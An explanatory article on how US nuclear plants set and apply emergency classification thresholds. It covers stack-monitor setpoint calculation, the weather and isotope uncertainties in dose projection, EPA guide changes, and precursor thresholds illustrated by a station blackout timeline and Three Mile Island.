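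If the dose doubles every five minutes, each tenfold step takes about 17 minutes. If the plant used its full half hour to declare and notify, the state could learn of the Site Area Emergency after the release had reached the threshold for a General Emergency.

The lower thresholds give no advance warning in a sudden failure. If the containment fails and the release jumps a thousandfold, the first projection may already exceed all three thresholds, in which case the plant goes straight to a General Emergency. Any earlier warning would have to come from conditions inside the plant.

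NUMARC recognized this, calling the time a plant might remain in one condition before reaching a higher class a critical element in setting thresholds. It also wanted plants to consider how long an evacuation takes, to reduce the chance of the plume passing while people are on the road. A ratio between two doses gives neither of these times, so a plant needs to know how fast its particular accident can develop.

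Monitor thresholds can also classify a slow release too low, because the guide counts the dose over four days but NEI has plants calculate the thresholds for one hour of exposure. A steady release of 10.5 millirem per hour would register as an Alert on the monitor, even though it would deliver about 1,000 millirem over four days. A dose calculation with a realistic duration would put the same release at the threshold of a General Emergency. The General Emergency threshold is 100 times the Alert threshold, and four days is 96 times as long as one hour, so a wrong assumption about duration can account for almost the whole gap between the two classes.

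NUMARC suggested one hour as a default and told plants to adjust the figure if their own analyses showed that most of the radioactivity would escape over a longer or shorter period.

The tenfold steps between classes can also shrink when a plant converts doses into instrument readings. NEI warns that the readings for different classes may overlap, depending on how they are calculated. Plants then have to adjust the readings so that a worsening release moves up through the classes in order.

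### When the guide changes

The class definitions refer to the EPA's exposure levels without giving a number, so their meaning changes whenever the EPA revises its guide. The thresholds are written in millirem and don't change until each plant revises its own scheme, so they can stop matching the definitions.

The EPA revised its manual soon after NUMARC had set its thresholds. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-72* (1991) informed every licensed plant of the new chapters that November, nine months after NUMARC's document. NUMARC had specified the dose to a child's thyroid, but by 2012 NEI was noting that the EPA's guidance provided for adult dose factors, although some states preferred to use a child's. A child's thyroid generally receives a higher dose than an adult's from breathing the same iodine, so 500 millirem to an adult corresponds to a larger release. Because the threshold stayed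 at 500 millirem, it became more lenient at plants that used the adult factors.

The larger mismatch came in 2017, when the EPA stopped recommending evacuation based on thyroid dose. NEI's Revision 6 still had thyroid thresholds for the three upper classes, and the highest equaled the EPA's discontinued thyroid guide for evacuation.

The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question (EPFAQ)* (2017) explained that plants did not have to do anything in response to the 2017 manual, and that programs built on the 1992 manual remain acceptable. NRC staff saw no conflict between the endorsed schemes and the new manual, because the schemes let a plant base its thresholds on either whole-body or thyroid dose. FEMA planned to start using the 2017 manual to evaluate state and local preparedness, but the NRC said this did not oblige plants or local authorities to change their plans.

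The NRC advised plants to follow their state and local authorities. A plant should consider removing its thyroid thresholds if those authorities adopt the 2017 manual, but can keep them if the authorities stay with the older approach. For plants removing them, the NRC supplied replacement wording that uses only whole-body dose. It reasoned that adopting this wording unchanged would not make a plant's emergency plan less effective, although each plant must still document its own analysis.

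This order makes sense given what happens if only one side changes. In the type of accident where the thyroid dose reaches 5 rem when the whole-body dose is only 0.4 rem, a plant with a thyroid threshold would declare a General Emergency. A state using the 2017 manual would normally have no reason to evacuate anyone on dose alone, because the whole-body dose would be well below 1 rem, so the declaration would be an overwarning by the state's standard.

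The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. Suppose the plant removes its thyroid threshold while the state still evacuates at a thyroid dose of 5 rem. In the same accident, the plant would declare only a Site Area Emergency even though the state's plan called for evacuation. The plant can avoid this by waiting for the authorities to remove their threshold first.

A smaller gap remains even when both sides adopt the new manual. The guide for potassium iodide still uses thyroid dose, so a state might begin distributing tablets while the plant is only at a Site Area Emergency. The NRC decided that potassium iodide didn't need its own action level, because the General Emergency is based on the guides for evacuation and sheltering, and the tablets supplement those measures. It suggested that plants in states that use the tablets update their dose assessment programs so the plants can recommend tablets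 when needed. It also saw no need for an action level to match the EPA's new guide for drinking water.

The NRC's replacement wording appears to contain a copying error. Its note on the Alert gives 1,000 millirem as the dose for choosing monitor readings, while NEI's original note gives 10. A plant that followed the note literally would not reach its Alert reading until the release was large enough for a General Emergency.

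The 2017 manual also adopted newer factors from the International Commission on Radiological Protection for converting an amount of radioactive material into a dose. The NRC didn't require plants to switch, so a plant and its state can calculate different doses from the same release and compare them with the same 1,000 millirem. The NRC recommended that they run their models side by side beforehand and find out why the results differ, because an unexpected disagreement during an accident could delay protective action.

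### What could move the thresholds next

The thresholds could change again without a change in the law, because they are set in industry guidance and each plant's own scheme, not in the NRC's regulations.

The radiation protection rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would not change the annual public limit or the guide, so both of NUMARC's original reasons for 100 millirem would still apply.

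If the EPA raised the starting point for evacuation to 5 rem, NEI's percentages and NUMARC's argument from the annual limit would give different thresholds. The percentages would put the Alert at 50 millirem and the Site Area Emergency at 500, so a plant's neighbours could receive almost five times the annual limit before the projected dose alone triggered a Site Area Emergency. NUMARC's argument would keep the Site Area Emergency at 100 millirem, which would be 2 percent of the new guide. Someone would then have to choose between the two reasons, which the industry has not yet had to do.

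The effects would go beyond the emergency classes, because regulators also use the guide to decide how much planning a site needs. The NRC and FEMA chose the 10-mile planning zone partly because they expected that doses from the accidents a plant is designed to withstand would not exceed the guide beyond that distance. For small modular reactors and other new designs, a 2023 NRC rule allows a zone based on the area where the projected dose could exceed 1 rem over 96 hours. That zone can be much smaller than 10 miles.

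The same figure helps show where little offsite planning is needed. NEI cites an NRC analysis that found the worst credible accident at a dry storage site for spent fuel would give a member of the public no more than 1 rem. The 2023 rule states its 1 rem as a number, so a new EPA guide would not change it. The NRC would have to amend the rule separately, and each plant would have to rewrite its own thresholds.

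## How a dose at the site boundary is projected from a monitor reading

Operators project the dose at the site boundary from the reading of a radiation monitor on the stack, the chimney through which the plant discharges air from its buildings. They cannot measure the projected dose directly, because most of it has not happened yet and the person who would receive it is at the site boundary. During an accident, staff convert the monitor reading into a dose through a series of multiplications. Before any accident, engineers do the same calculation in reverse to find the reading that corresponds to 1,000 millirem. The plant writes this reading, called the setpoint, into its emergency action levels.

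*Estimate of Offsite Dose* (1983), an emergency procedure from the Palisades Nuclear Plant in Michigan, shows how to calculate dose from a monitor reading by hand. Plants now use software, but the quantities are the same.

### From counts to rem

A stack monitor registers radiation in counts per minute. Staff subtract the reading taken before the release and convert the remainder into a concentration of noble gases, mainly krypton and xenon. These gases react with almost nothing, so they pass through filters that would catch other materials. Staff then multiply the concentration by the flow of air up the stack to get the release rate in curies per second. A curie is an amount of radioactive material in which 37 billion atoms decay each second.

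The plume then spreads out. The atmospheric dilution factor, written χ/Q ("chi over Q"), is the air concentration at a point downwind divided by the release rate. If χ/Q is 0.0001 at the boundary, a release of 1 curie per second produces 0.0001 curies per cubic metre there.

A dose factor turns that concentration into a dose rate. Palisades used 430 for whole-body dose, meaning that a person surrounded by air with 1 curie per cubic metre would receive 430 rem per hour. The last step multiplies by the exposure time. In full:

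D = k × (M − B) × F × (χ/Q) × K × T

- D is the projected dose, in rem.
- k is the monitor's calibration factor, in curies per cubic metre for each count per minute.
- M is the monitor reading during the release, and B the background reading before it, both in counts per minute.
- F is the air flow up the stack, in cubic metres per second.
- χ/Q is the dilution factor at the chosen point, in seconds per cubic metre.
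- K is the dose factor for the assumed mix of isotopes, in rem per hour for each curie per cubic metre.
- T is the exposure time, in hours.

The thyroid dose needs a separate calculation because the stack monitor conversion applies to noble gases, not iodine. Palisades staff assumed that iodine was escaping at one-thousandth of the noble gas rate, then applied a dose factor for a child's thyroid.

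### Working back to a setpoint

Solving the formula for the monitor reading gives:

M = B + D / (k × F × (χ/Q) × K × T)

The example below uses the dose factor from Palisades and round, illustrative numbers for the plant's stack, monitor and weather. T is 1 because NEI has plants calculate their setpoints for one hour of exposure. Palisades assumed two hours because its procedure was for estimating doses during an accident.

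1. To deliver 1 rem in one hour, the air at the boundary must contain 1/430, or 0.00233, curies per cubic metre.
2. If χ/Q is 0.0001, the stack must be releasing 23.3 curies per second.
3. If 30 cubic metres of air leave the stack each second, each cubic metre must contain 0.775 curies.
4. If one count per minute corresponds to a millionth of a curie per cubic metre, the monitor will read 775,000 counts per minute above background.

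That is the setpoint for a General Emergency. The setpoint for a Site Area Emergency is a tenth of it (77,500), and the setpoint for an Alert is a hundredth (7,750), because NEI tells plants to assume the same weather and isotope mix for all three.

The instrument may not read that high. Suppose this one is accurate only up to 750,000 counts per minute, slightly below the calculated setpoint. NEI would let the plant use a reading at 90 to 95 percent of the accurate maximum, or 675,000 to 712,500. If the calculated setpoint is more than about 110 percent of the accurate maximum, the plant may leave that monitor out and find another threshold. Engineers also have to check for automatic features that spoil the reading, such as a purge that starts when the monitor reaches a certain level.

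Actual setpoint calculations take more than four steps. When Brunswick Steam Electric Plant (2015), in North Carolina, applied to adopt NEI's Revision 6, the calculation of its thresholds for gaseous releases filled 32 pages of the filing.

### Three routes to the same threshold

The preset reading is one of three ways to reach each dose threshold. Under NEI's Revision 6, a plant enters a General Emergency if any of these happens:

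- A listed monitor stays above its setpoint for 15 minutes or longer.
- A dose assessment using the actual weather gives more than 1,000 millirem to the whole body, or 5,000 to the thyroid, at or beyond the boundary point.
- A survey team at or beyond that point measures more than 1,000 milliroentgen per hour and expects the rate to last at least an hour, or its air samples imply more than 5,000 millirem to the thyroid from one hour of breathing.

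A milliroentgen is a unit of gamma exposure that emergency planners treat as roughly equal to a millirem. The field team measures with the instrument's window closed, which blocks the less penetrating beta radiation. NEI chose this reading because field teams can generally report only a "whole body" dose rate. The reading covers external radiation but not the dose from inhaled material, which is one reason to analyse air samples as well.

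The Emergency Director uses the preset monitor reading, or setpoint, only until a dose assessment based on actual weather is available. The reason, NEI explained in 2024, is that engineers calculate setpoints backwards from a dose using assumed weather and an assumed release, so the dose projected during an actual release may be higher or lower than the dose the setpoint represents. Suppose the monitor in the example has read 800,000 counts per minute for 20 minutes. If no assessment is finished, the plant is in a General Emergency. If staff already have one showing 250 millirem because the wind is strong, the release alone makes this a Site Area Emergency.

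NEI gives neither the survey nor the assessment priority, so a survey measurement above the threshold is enough to declare an emergency, even if the calculated dose is lower.

The 15-minute requirement screens out brief spikes. After 15 minutes of a steady release at the setpoint, a person at the boundary has received only about 250 millirem, so the director declares the emergency on the assumption that the release will continue at the same rate for another 45 minutes. If nobody knows when the release began, the director should assume that the 15 minutes have passed. If operators have closed off the release path and stopped the flow past the monitor, the reading no longer counts toward a declaration.

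Under Revision 6, staff can also declare an Alert based on the analysis of a liquid sample. NEI removed this option in 2024 because collecting a sample in the field and taking it to a laboratory could take several hours, and the rules allow only 15 minutes for an assessment. The 2024 revision also deleted the Unusual Event for releases above twice the discharge limits, because NEI decided that such a minor loss of control did not need an emergency declaration. The Alert, at 10 millirem, is now the lowest class that a radioactive release can trigger by its size alone.

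### Why the template leaves out real-time projection

Some plants have systems that project offsite dose continuously, without staff having to start an assessment. Such a system could in principle replace the setpoints, which rely on assumed weather. NEI leaves these systems out of its template because many plants don't have one. At plants that do, the system may not be covered by the Technical Specifications, the part of the operating licence that governs the condition and testing of important equipment. A plant may ask to base an action level on its real-time system, and NEI says approval will be decided case by case.

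NEI treats radiation monitors around the site perimeter in the same way. Many plants lack them, and those that have them may not maintain them to the standard of plant equipment. Environmental factors can also affect the readings.

These reasons concern availability and upkeep. NEI does not argue that continuous projections are less accurate than a setpoint, and they should often be more accurate because they can use current weather. But a neglected system could trigger a false evacuation or miss a real release. In 2024 NEI added a section warning plants about past problems with the instruments that support dose projection and the need to check that staff calibrate and maintain them.

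### What the weather does to the dose

In the standard model of a plume from a source near the ground, the dilution factor along the centre line is:

χ/Q = 1 / (π × u × σy × σz)

Here u is the wind speed, and σy and σz measure how far the plume has spread sideways and vertically. Doubling the wind speed halves the concentration, because the same release mixes into twice as much passing air. If sunshine stirs the air until the plume is three times as wide and three times as deep, the concentration falls to a ninth.

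To estimate how much a plume will spread, meteorologists sort the atmosphere into stability classes, from A (the most turbulent) to F (the calmest). Staff at Palisades determined the class from the difference in air temperature between 10 and 60 metres up a tower. Air that cools quickly with height tends to mix, while warm air above cool air holds a plume together. If the tower failed, staff could telephone a computer service for recent hourly observations from Benton Harbor, a nearby city.

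For a quick estimate, Palisades assumed class E and a wind of 2 metres per second, a combination typical of a quiet night. It called the result conservative, meaning more likely to overstate the dose than understate it. In a wind of 8 metres per second, the same release would give at most a quarter of the estimated dose, and probably less, because strong wind also mixes the air.

Each setpoint assumes particular weather conditions. NEI lets plants take their dilution factors either from their emergency dose methods or from the manuals they use for routine discharges. Those manuals typically use annual averages. Over a year, the wind carries the plume away from any one point most of the time, so the average can easily be ten times smaller than the dilution factor under a plume on a still night. If the plant in the example used 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, its General Emergency setpoint would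 rise to 7.75 million counts per minute, and a release that delivered 1,000 millirem on a still night would register as only a Site Area Emergency.

Weather also controls how quickly the dose falls off beyond the boundary. The EPA's 1992 manual has a rule for extending one measurement to other distances along the plume:

D2 = D1 × (R1/R2)^y

D1 is the dose rate at distance R1, D2 is the rate at distance R2, and y depends on stability. If a team measures 1,000 millirem per hour one mile from the plant, the rule gives the following:

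| Conditions | y | Rate at 10 miles, millirem per hour | Distance at which the rate falls to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sun, light wind (classes A and B) | 2 | 10 | 3.2 miles |
| Moderate mixing (C and D) | 1.5 | 32 | 4.6 miles |
| Clear night, light wind (E and F) | 1 | 100 | 10 miles |

For the same dose rate at one mile, radiation at the edge of the planning zone is therefore ten times as high on a calm night as on a sunny day.

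The rule can also be used to estimate the dose rate closer to the plant, and that estimate can decide the emergency class. Suppose the boundary is half a mile from the stack, but the only road under the plume is two miles out, where a team measures 110 millirem per hour. That rate, if it lasts an hour, is enough for a Site Area Emergency. The boundary is a quarter of that distance from the stack, so the rate there is 440 millirem per hour if y is 1, 880 if it is 1.5 and 1,760 if it is 2. Only the last figure would justify a General Emergency. Sunny weather makes the plume weaken faster with distance, so a given reading at two miles implies a larger release and a higher dose at the boundary.

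### What the plume is made of

Equal amounts of two radioactive gases can deliver very different doses. *Evaluation of Gaseous Effluent Monitor Major Scram Setpoint* (Barvitskie, 2017) lists dose coefficients for a research reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose stack monitor has a setpoint for shutting the reactor down. At 400 metres, 1,000 curies of krypton-88 deliver 2.7 millirem, about 80 times the 0.034 millirem from the same amount of xenon-133.

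The mix changes with time because the most potent gases tend to decay fastest. Krypton-88 loses half its activity in under three hours, while xenon-133 takes about five days. Weighted by the quantities Barvitskie gives for each gas in a used fuel element, the average dose from fresh gas is about 1 millirem per 1,000 curies. If the gas first stays inside the building for a day, decay reduces that average to about 0.04 millirem. A projection that assumed fresh gas would then overstate the dose per curie by a factor of about 25.

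In practice the error should be smaller. Staff know when the reactor shut down, and Palisades gave them a curve for adjusting the monitor's calibration to the age of the gas. A detector that responds to gamma energy also reads lower for the weaker gases, which offsets part of the difference. Engineers can't apply either correction to a setpoint, because they have to choose one gas mix in advance.

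Using the same isotope mix for all three classes keeps the setpoints in the right order, but the mix cannot be accurate for all of them. A release large enough for a General Emergency probably comes from badly damaged fuel, while an Alert might come from a leak of ordinary coolant, which contains different isotopes in different proportions.

Iodine is even harder to estimate. For releases up the stack, Palisades assumed one part iodine to 1,000 parts noble gas. When a steam generator tube breaks, radioactive coolant leaks into the steam system and can escape without passing through the containment. The plant's default values for that accident imply 40 parts iodine to 100 parts noble gas, 400 times the ratio assumed for the stack. The comparison is rough because the plant weighted the noble gas figure by energy. The thyroid dose is directly proportional to the iodine ratio, so staff who applied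 the wrong assumption could misjudge that dose by more than two classes.

### One hour of exposure and a four-day guide

The one-hour setpoints and the four-day guide agree only if the release lasts about an hour and leaves little radioactive material behind. NRC and FEMA expect releases to last from half an hour to a few days.

The table below compares steady releases that each deliver 1,200 millirem at the boundary. That dose exceeds the guide, so each release should lead to a General Emergency. The last column shows the class that a setpoint based on one hour would give if the weather and the mix match the engineers' assumptions.

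| Length of release | Dose rate at the boundary, millirem per hour | Class from the preset reading |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2,400 | General Emergency |
| 1 hour | 1,200 | General Emergency |
| 2 hours | 600 | Site Area Emergency |
| 8 hours | 150 | Site Area Emergency |
| 24 hours | 50 | Alert |
| 4 days | 12.5 | Alert |

Short releases produce the opposite error. A release of 1,200 millirem per hour that stops after 20 minutes delivers 400 millirem, well below the guide, but it puts the plant in a General Emergency after 15 minutes.

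Setting T to 96 hours would remove the first error and make the second much worse. The General Emergency setpoint in the example would fall from 775,000 counts per minute to about 8,100. An hour-long release at that level would deliver only about 10 millirem, and the plant would still declare a General Emergency. No single exposure time suits every accident, so one hour is a compromise that works well for fast, large releases but depends on a later dose assessment to catch slow ones.

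The assessment fixes the problem only if staff enter a realistic duration. Palisades' 1983 procedure used two hours for every release, so a release that lasted a day would deliver 12 times the estimated dose.

Noble gases blow away with the plume, but iodine and other particles settle on the ground and continue to irradiate people after the plume has passed. A four-day dose also includes that radiation, which a setpoint based on an hour in a cloud of noble gas leaves out.

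### How large the error can be

NEI acknowledges that projections made during an accident will differ from the doses behind the setpoints, but it does not say by how much. The formula multiplies its inputs, so their errors multiply too. Suppose that dilution, isotope mix and duration could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all three errors are in the same direction, the projection is wrong by a factor of 27. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and a typical combined error is a factor of about seven. The classes are a factor of ten apart, so an error of that size would often put a plant one class too high or too low, and only occasionally two.

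Even a single plant's methods may disagree. In its quick method, Palisades multiplied the release rate by the dilution factor and by 860 to get a whole-body dose. The data sheet for its fuller method, which used maps of the plume, has 2,890 in place of 860. The maps may express dilution differently, which would explain some of the gap. If they don't, the two methods differ by a factor of 3.4 even when the weather inputs are correct.

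The procedure also tended to overestimate the dose. Staff were to update the calculation if the release rate rose or the wind dropped, both of which increase the dose. There was no matching instruction for a falling release rate or a rising wind, although staff were to review the data at least every half hour.

Before a release, the largest source of error is the amount of radioactive material that will escape. The stack monitor still reads background, so the formula gives a dose of zero however badly the fuel is damaged, and staff have to assume a release. *Offsite Dose Assessment (Manual)*, another plant's emergency procedure, has a method that takes the release from accidents already analysed in the plant's safety report. RASCAL, the computer code that NRC staff use for their own projections, can estimate a release from the condition of the reactor. With either method, the result depends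 on whether the containment holds, which can change the release a thousandfold, far more than a wind error of a factor of four or five.

The Palisades defaults for a broken steam generator tube show that the emergency class can depend on the assumed release. When staff did not know how much coolant had leaked or how radioactive it was, the procedure had them assume 81,900 gallons and a standard noble gas content. That comes to about 31,000 curies, or 4.3 curies per second over two hours. With a dilution factor of 0.0001 and the multiplier of 860, the projected dose is 370 millirem, which is in the range for a Site Area Emergency. If a tenth of that volume had leaked, the dose would be 37 millirem, which is in the range for an Alert.

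Once a monitor is measuring the release, the main uncertainties in the dose rate at the boundary are dilution and, until someone analyses a sample, the isotope mix. The release rate can still be uncertain if material escapes by a path with no monitor. Palisades also planned for releases that would drive both of its ordinary stack monitors off the scale, in which case staff would switch to a monitor with a higher range.

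A survey at the boundary removes most of these uncertainties, because the team measures the dose rate that results from the actual release, mix and weather. Palisades staff could also work backwards from a field measurement of iodine, dividing the concentration by the dilution factor, χ/Q, to get the release rate. The plant considered this more accurate than assuming one part in 1,000. An error in χ/Q makes the calculated release rate wrong, but the error cancels if staff use the same factor to project the dose at the place where the team took the measurement. It does not cancel if they project to a different distance or after the wind has changed.

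The largest remaining unknown is how long the release will last. If a team measures 600 milliroentgen per hour at the boundary, the external dose will be about 600 millirem if the release stops after an hour, and 1,200 if it continues for two. The team cannot determine the duration from the survey, because it depends on how much radioactive gas is left in the building, how much pressure is driving it out and whether operators can close the leak.

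## Dose thresholds compared with thresholds set on plant conditions

Precursor thresholds, such as a dead electrical bus or a failed barrier, can be applied before a release begins without projecting a dose from weather data and a guess at the size of the release. However, someone must have worked out beforehand that the condition can lead to harm.

### Meaning, trigger and measurement

It is easy to confuse what an emergency class means, what triggers it and what the staff measure. The meaning is the class definition. The trigger is the threshold the plant adopted in advance, and the measurement is whatever an operator reads to see whether the plant has crossed it. These examples come from NEI's Revision 6:

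| Class and meaning | Trigger | What staff measure |
|---|---|---|
| Site Area Emergency: major failure of functions that protect the public | No alternating current (AC) for 15 minutes | Status of the emergency buses |
| Site Area Emergency: the same meaning | More than 100 millirem at the boundary | Counts per minute on a stack monitor |
| Alert: substantial decline in safety | More than 15 milliroentgen per hour in the control room | Dose rate in the control room |
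| General Emergency: severe core damage, containment in doubt | Two barriers lost and the third potentially lost | Radiation, pressure and water level inside the plant |

A threshold's unit does not show whether it is a precursor threshold or a consequence threshold. The control room figure is a dose rate, yet it is a precursor threshold. NEI derived it from a design limit of 5 rem in 30 days, adjusted for the time people would spend in the room. The concern is that radiation could keep operators from running the plant or shutting it down, and the reading does not measure the dose that people living nearby might receive. A stack monitor's setpoint is in counts per minute, but it is a consequence threshold because engineers calculated it from a dose at the boundary.

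People misjudge declarations when they confuse what an emergency class means with what triggers it. Suppose a plant loses all AC power for 40 minutes, declares a Site Area Emergency and then recovers with no release. The declaration was correct, though a neighbour might call it a false alarm, because the class means that important safety functions have failed or probably will, and for 40 minutes they had. It would have been wrong only if the plant had never lost AC power.

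### Precursor thresholds also rest on expected harm

Most precursor thresholds contain no dose figure, but many of them come from an analysis of doses or releases. The clearest case is a reading on the radiation monitor inside the containment of a boiling-water reactor. Engineers calculate it in three steps:

1. They assume that 20 percent of the fuel cladding has failed, and work out how much radioactive gas and iodine the coolant would then hold.
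2. They assume that all of the coolant escapes into the containment at once.
3. They calculate what the monitor would read.

If the monitor exceeds that figure in an accident, the containment counts as potentially lost, even if it is undamaged. Radiation can reach that level there only if the cladding and the coolant system have already failed, so the plant declares a General Emergency.

The 20 percent figure for cladding failure comes from an NRC manual on estimating releases. According to NEI, the manual indicates that a major release requiring offsite protective action needs cladding failure above roughly that level. The cladding counts as lost much earlier, at about 2 to 5 percent damage. At the higher figure, engineers expect the public to need protection if the containment fails, and they have turned that expectation into a reading operators can take while the radioactive material is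 still inside the building.

The two kinds of threshold differ mainly in when someone analyses the consequences. For a precursor threshold, engineers analyse them years ahead, with time for review, but have to assume a typical accident. For a dose assessment, staff analyse them during the accident, using the actual wind and release, but under pressure and usually after material has started to escape. A stack monitor's setpoint falls in between, because engineers calculate it in advance but it is useful only once there is a release to measure.

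Expected consequences also determine which classes a site needs. A plant that has closed permanently and removed its fuel from the reactor can use only Unusual Events and Alerts. To qualify for the lighter rules, its owner must show that no credible event could cause a significant release beyond the site boundary. The EPA applies similar reasoning to naval ship reactors. It says immediate protective actions based on plant conditions do not apply to them, because they could release less than about 1 percent of the radioactivity in a typical commercial plant.

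The link from condition to harm is often looser than in the 20 percent example. NEI's criteria for a Site Area Emergency include an event that "may lead to" the loss of several barriers within a relatively short time, with no minimum probability specified. The drafters consulted probabilistic safety assessments, which identified the accidents that contribute most to delayed deaths, including long blackouts, failed pump seals and accidents in which material bypasses the containment. But NEI treats emergency planning as a safeguard that should not depend on the assessed risk of any one accident, so it used the assessments to inform its choices without setting a numerical cut-off.

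### Power, pool water and barriers

For a hot reactor, the thresholds for electrical power form a ladder:

| Condition | Class |
|---|---|
| One AC source left for 15 minutes, so that one more failure would cut all AC power to safety systems | Alert |
| No AC power for 15 minutes | Site Area Emergency |
| No AC power, and either it is unlikely to return within the coping period or the core is not being cooled adequately | General Emergency |
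| No AC power and no vital battery power for 15 minutes | General Emergency |

The coping period is how long, in hours, the plant can withstand a total loss of AC power according to its own analysis. After that, NEI expects the accident to become harder to predict and the risk to several barriers to rise. The 15-minute limits screen out momentary losses. Batteries matter because they supply the direct current operators need to monitor and control the safety systems.

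Plants store used fuel in pools of water, which cools the fuel and shields people from its radiation. Emergency classes for these pools depend on the water level. An unplanned drop that raises radiation nearby is an Unusual Event. If the water falls to about the level needed to shield a person standing beside the pool, the plant declares an Alert. It declares a Site Area Emergency at a lower level, where the water still covers the fuel but staff should no longer delay adding water. If they cannot restore that level within 60 minutes, the plant declares a General Emergency.

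Plants can use these thresholds because the NRC ordered them in March 2012 to install reliable water-level instruments in their spent fuel pools, with a backup and independent power. The order followed the Fukushima accident, in which the pools lost cooling but kept enough water to prevent this from damaging the fuel. NEI included thresholds for the two lower pool levels as an independent check, although it expects a plant to meet some other threshold for the same class well before the water drops to either level.

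The third main group of thresholds counts lost barriers, and it gives the containment less weight than the other two barriers when it fails alone. If the containment does not seal when it should but the fuel and coolant system are sound, the plant declares only an Unusual Event, because there is little radioactive material in the containment to escape. If the cladding is also damaged, the plant declares a Site Area Emergency.

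### Why plants do not wait for the containment to fail

After severe core damage, the barriers' order of importance reverses, and almost everything depends on the containment. Engineers find this barrier's behaviour the hardest to predict, so an intact containment is not enough to avoid declaring a General Emergency.

NEI's thresholds for a potentially lost containment include pressure rising above what the building was designed for, hydrogen building up until it can explode, and molten fuel breaking through the reactor vessel, which makes containment failure more likely. Operators may also open the containment to relieve pressure or remove hydrogen, even if the release will exceed the normal limits, and NEI counts that as a lost barrier too. A plant that waited for any of these events would warn its neighbours only as the release began.

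The EPA also wants first warnings to be based on plant conditions. It advises planners to designate an area near each plant where officials act immediately when specified conditions occur. Officials can limit this immediate action to the most severe accidents, or to times when the operator cannot quickly supply a dose projection. They then use dose projections to decide whether to evacuate or shelter people in other areas, particularly downwind.

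The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, gives similar advice in its *Generic assessment procedures for determining protective actions during a reactor accident* (1997). It says the first actions must be based on plant conditions and then refined using measurements taken outside the plant. Large doses can kill or injure people quickly, so officials must act before a release or shortly after it to prevent deaths and injuries. The IAEA also warns against letting meetings or detailed calculations delay the first steps, since severe accidents are poorly understood and reliable information is scarce early on.

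Measured dose becomes more important later. The IAEA uses "operational intervention levels", which are quantities that field instruments can measure directly, such as the dose rate above contaminated ground. Experts calculate default values before any accident and revise them once they know what has escaped. These levels guide decisions on relocation and food, for which officials have days to act and the main aim is to reduce cancer.

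In 1987, scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source in Goiânia, Brazil. No reactor was involved, so officials had no plant conditions to watch and had to rely on measured dose from the start. IAEA's *Development of an extended framework for emergency response criteria* (2005) describes how hard it was to choose thresholds during the emergency. Under pressure of time and politics, officials based their actions on the ordinary public limit of 500 millirem a year, a quarter of the first-year dose at which the EPA recommends relocation. The IAEA judged that the resulting clean-up and disposal costs did not appear justified. The episode is a good argument for setting dose thresholds in advance, but a weaker one against using dose at all, because Brazil's problem was the number it chose.

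### A long blackout

Precursor thresholds have their largest advantage in a station blackout, the total loss of AC power. In an illustrative timeline, a hot reactor with a four-hour coping period loses all AC power at midnight, and a large release starts at 8 a.m. The release delivers 2,000 millirem per hour at the boundary.

| Time | Class from plant conditions | Class from measured release |
|---|---|---|
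| 12:15 a.m. | Site Area Emergency: no AC power for 15 minutes | None |
| 1:00 a.m. | General Emergency: engineers find the generators flooded and expect no power by 4:00 | None |
| 8:00 a.m. | General Emergency continues | None, but the stack monitor starts to rise |
| 8:15 a.m. | General Emergency continues | General Emergency: reading above the setpoint for 15 minutes |

The precursor threshold gives seven hours' warning of the release. The dose threshold gives its warning 15 minutes after the release begins, when a person at the boundary has received 500 millirem, half the guide. Even if the engineers had stayed hopeful about repairing the generators, the General Emergency would have come by 4 a.m., four hours before the release. NEI tells directors not to delay the declaration for repairs that are unlikely to work.

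In *Protective Actions as a Factor in Power Reactor Siting*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study for the NRC, Gant and Schweitzer (1984) calculated the effects of evacuation in the worst release then considered plausible. Their results suggested that no evacuees would die from acute radiation exposure if they had one hour's warning before the release, took an hour to leave and then drove directly away at 10 miles per hour. Driving faster added little benefit. The result was cautious because, according to Gant and Schweitzer, the estimated releases were probably two to five times too large.

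With the same hour to prepare, a family five miles from the blacked-out plant could hear of the General Emergency at 1:15 a.m., leave at 2:15 and be ten miles away by 2:45. If the state had only the dose threshold, the family would hear at 8:30 and leave at 9:30, half an hour after a plume in a 5 mph wind would have reached their house.

Any dose staff projected at 1 a.m. would depend mostly on whether they assumed the containment would hold. Staff who use a dose threshold this way are judging plant conditions and then adding a calculation.

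A blackout can also disable the instruments. NEI does not require the instruments used for its action levels to have emergency power, so a stack monitor might stop working during an accident in which it is needed. The blackout can hamper monitoring of the barriers too, but operators can tell that the buses have lost power without a working radiation monitor.

The illustration favours the precursor threshold because the accident is slow. If the accident were at the fast end of the NRC and FEMA range, half an hour, the state would have almost no notice. And if power returned at 3 a.m., two hours after the General Emergency, people would have left home for a release that never came.

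### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island, about half of the core melted, but the containment kept most of the radioactive material inside. The NRC has estimated that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, and that nobody at the site boundary could have received as much as 100 millirem.

Under today's dose thresholds, a release of that size would be an Alert at most, since a Site Area Emergency starts at 100 millirem. But the accident would be at least a Site Area Emergency under the barrier thresholds, because two barriers were lost. The cladding had failed across much of the core, and coolant had escaped through a valve that stuck open. NEI's table for pressurized-water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island, also counts containment radiation above a set level as a potential loss of the third barrier. With so much fuel damage, the plant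 would almost certainly have exceeded that level and declared a General Emergency.

Under the rules of the time, the operators declared a general emergency about three and a half hours after the accident began. Officials never ordered the public to evacuate, but they later advised pregnant women and young children near the plant to leave, as Gant and Schweitzer note.

Whether a General Emergency would be a false alarm depends on which part of the definition one uses. The core was severely damaged and the containment might have failed, so the plant's state fitted the class. The class also leads people to expect doses above the guide beyond the immediate site area, and those did not occur. A reviewer would call the declaration a two-class overestimate based on its outcome, but would probably call it correct based on what the operators could have known that morning.

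The evacuation figures in the EPA's 1992 manual can be used to estimate roughly how often a precursor threshold can be wrong and still do more good than harm. The risk of death from the drive equals the cancer risk from about 0.03 rem. Suppose evacuation would spare each person 5 rem if the containment failed. The expected dose avoided is 5 rem times the probability of failure, which exceeds 0.03 rem when that probability is above 0.6 percent. Evacuating healthy people could therefore be right on health grounds even if the containment held 99 times in 100.

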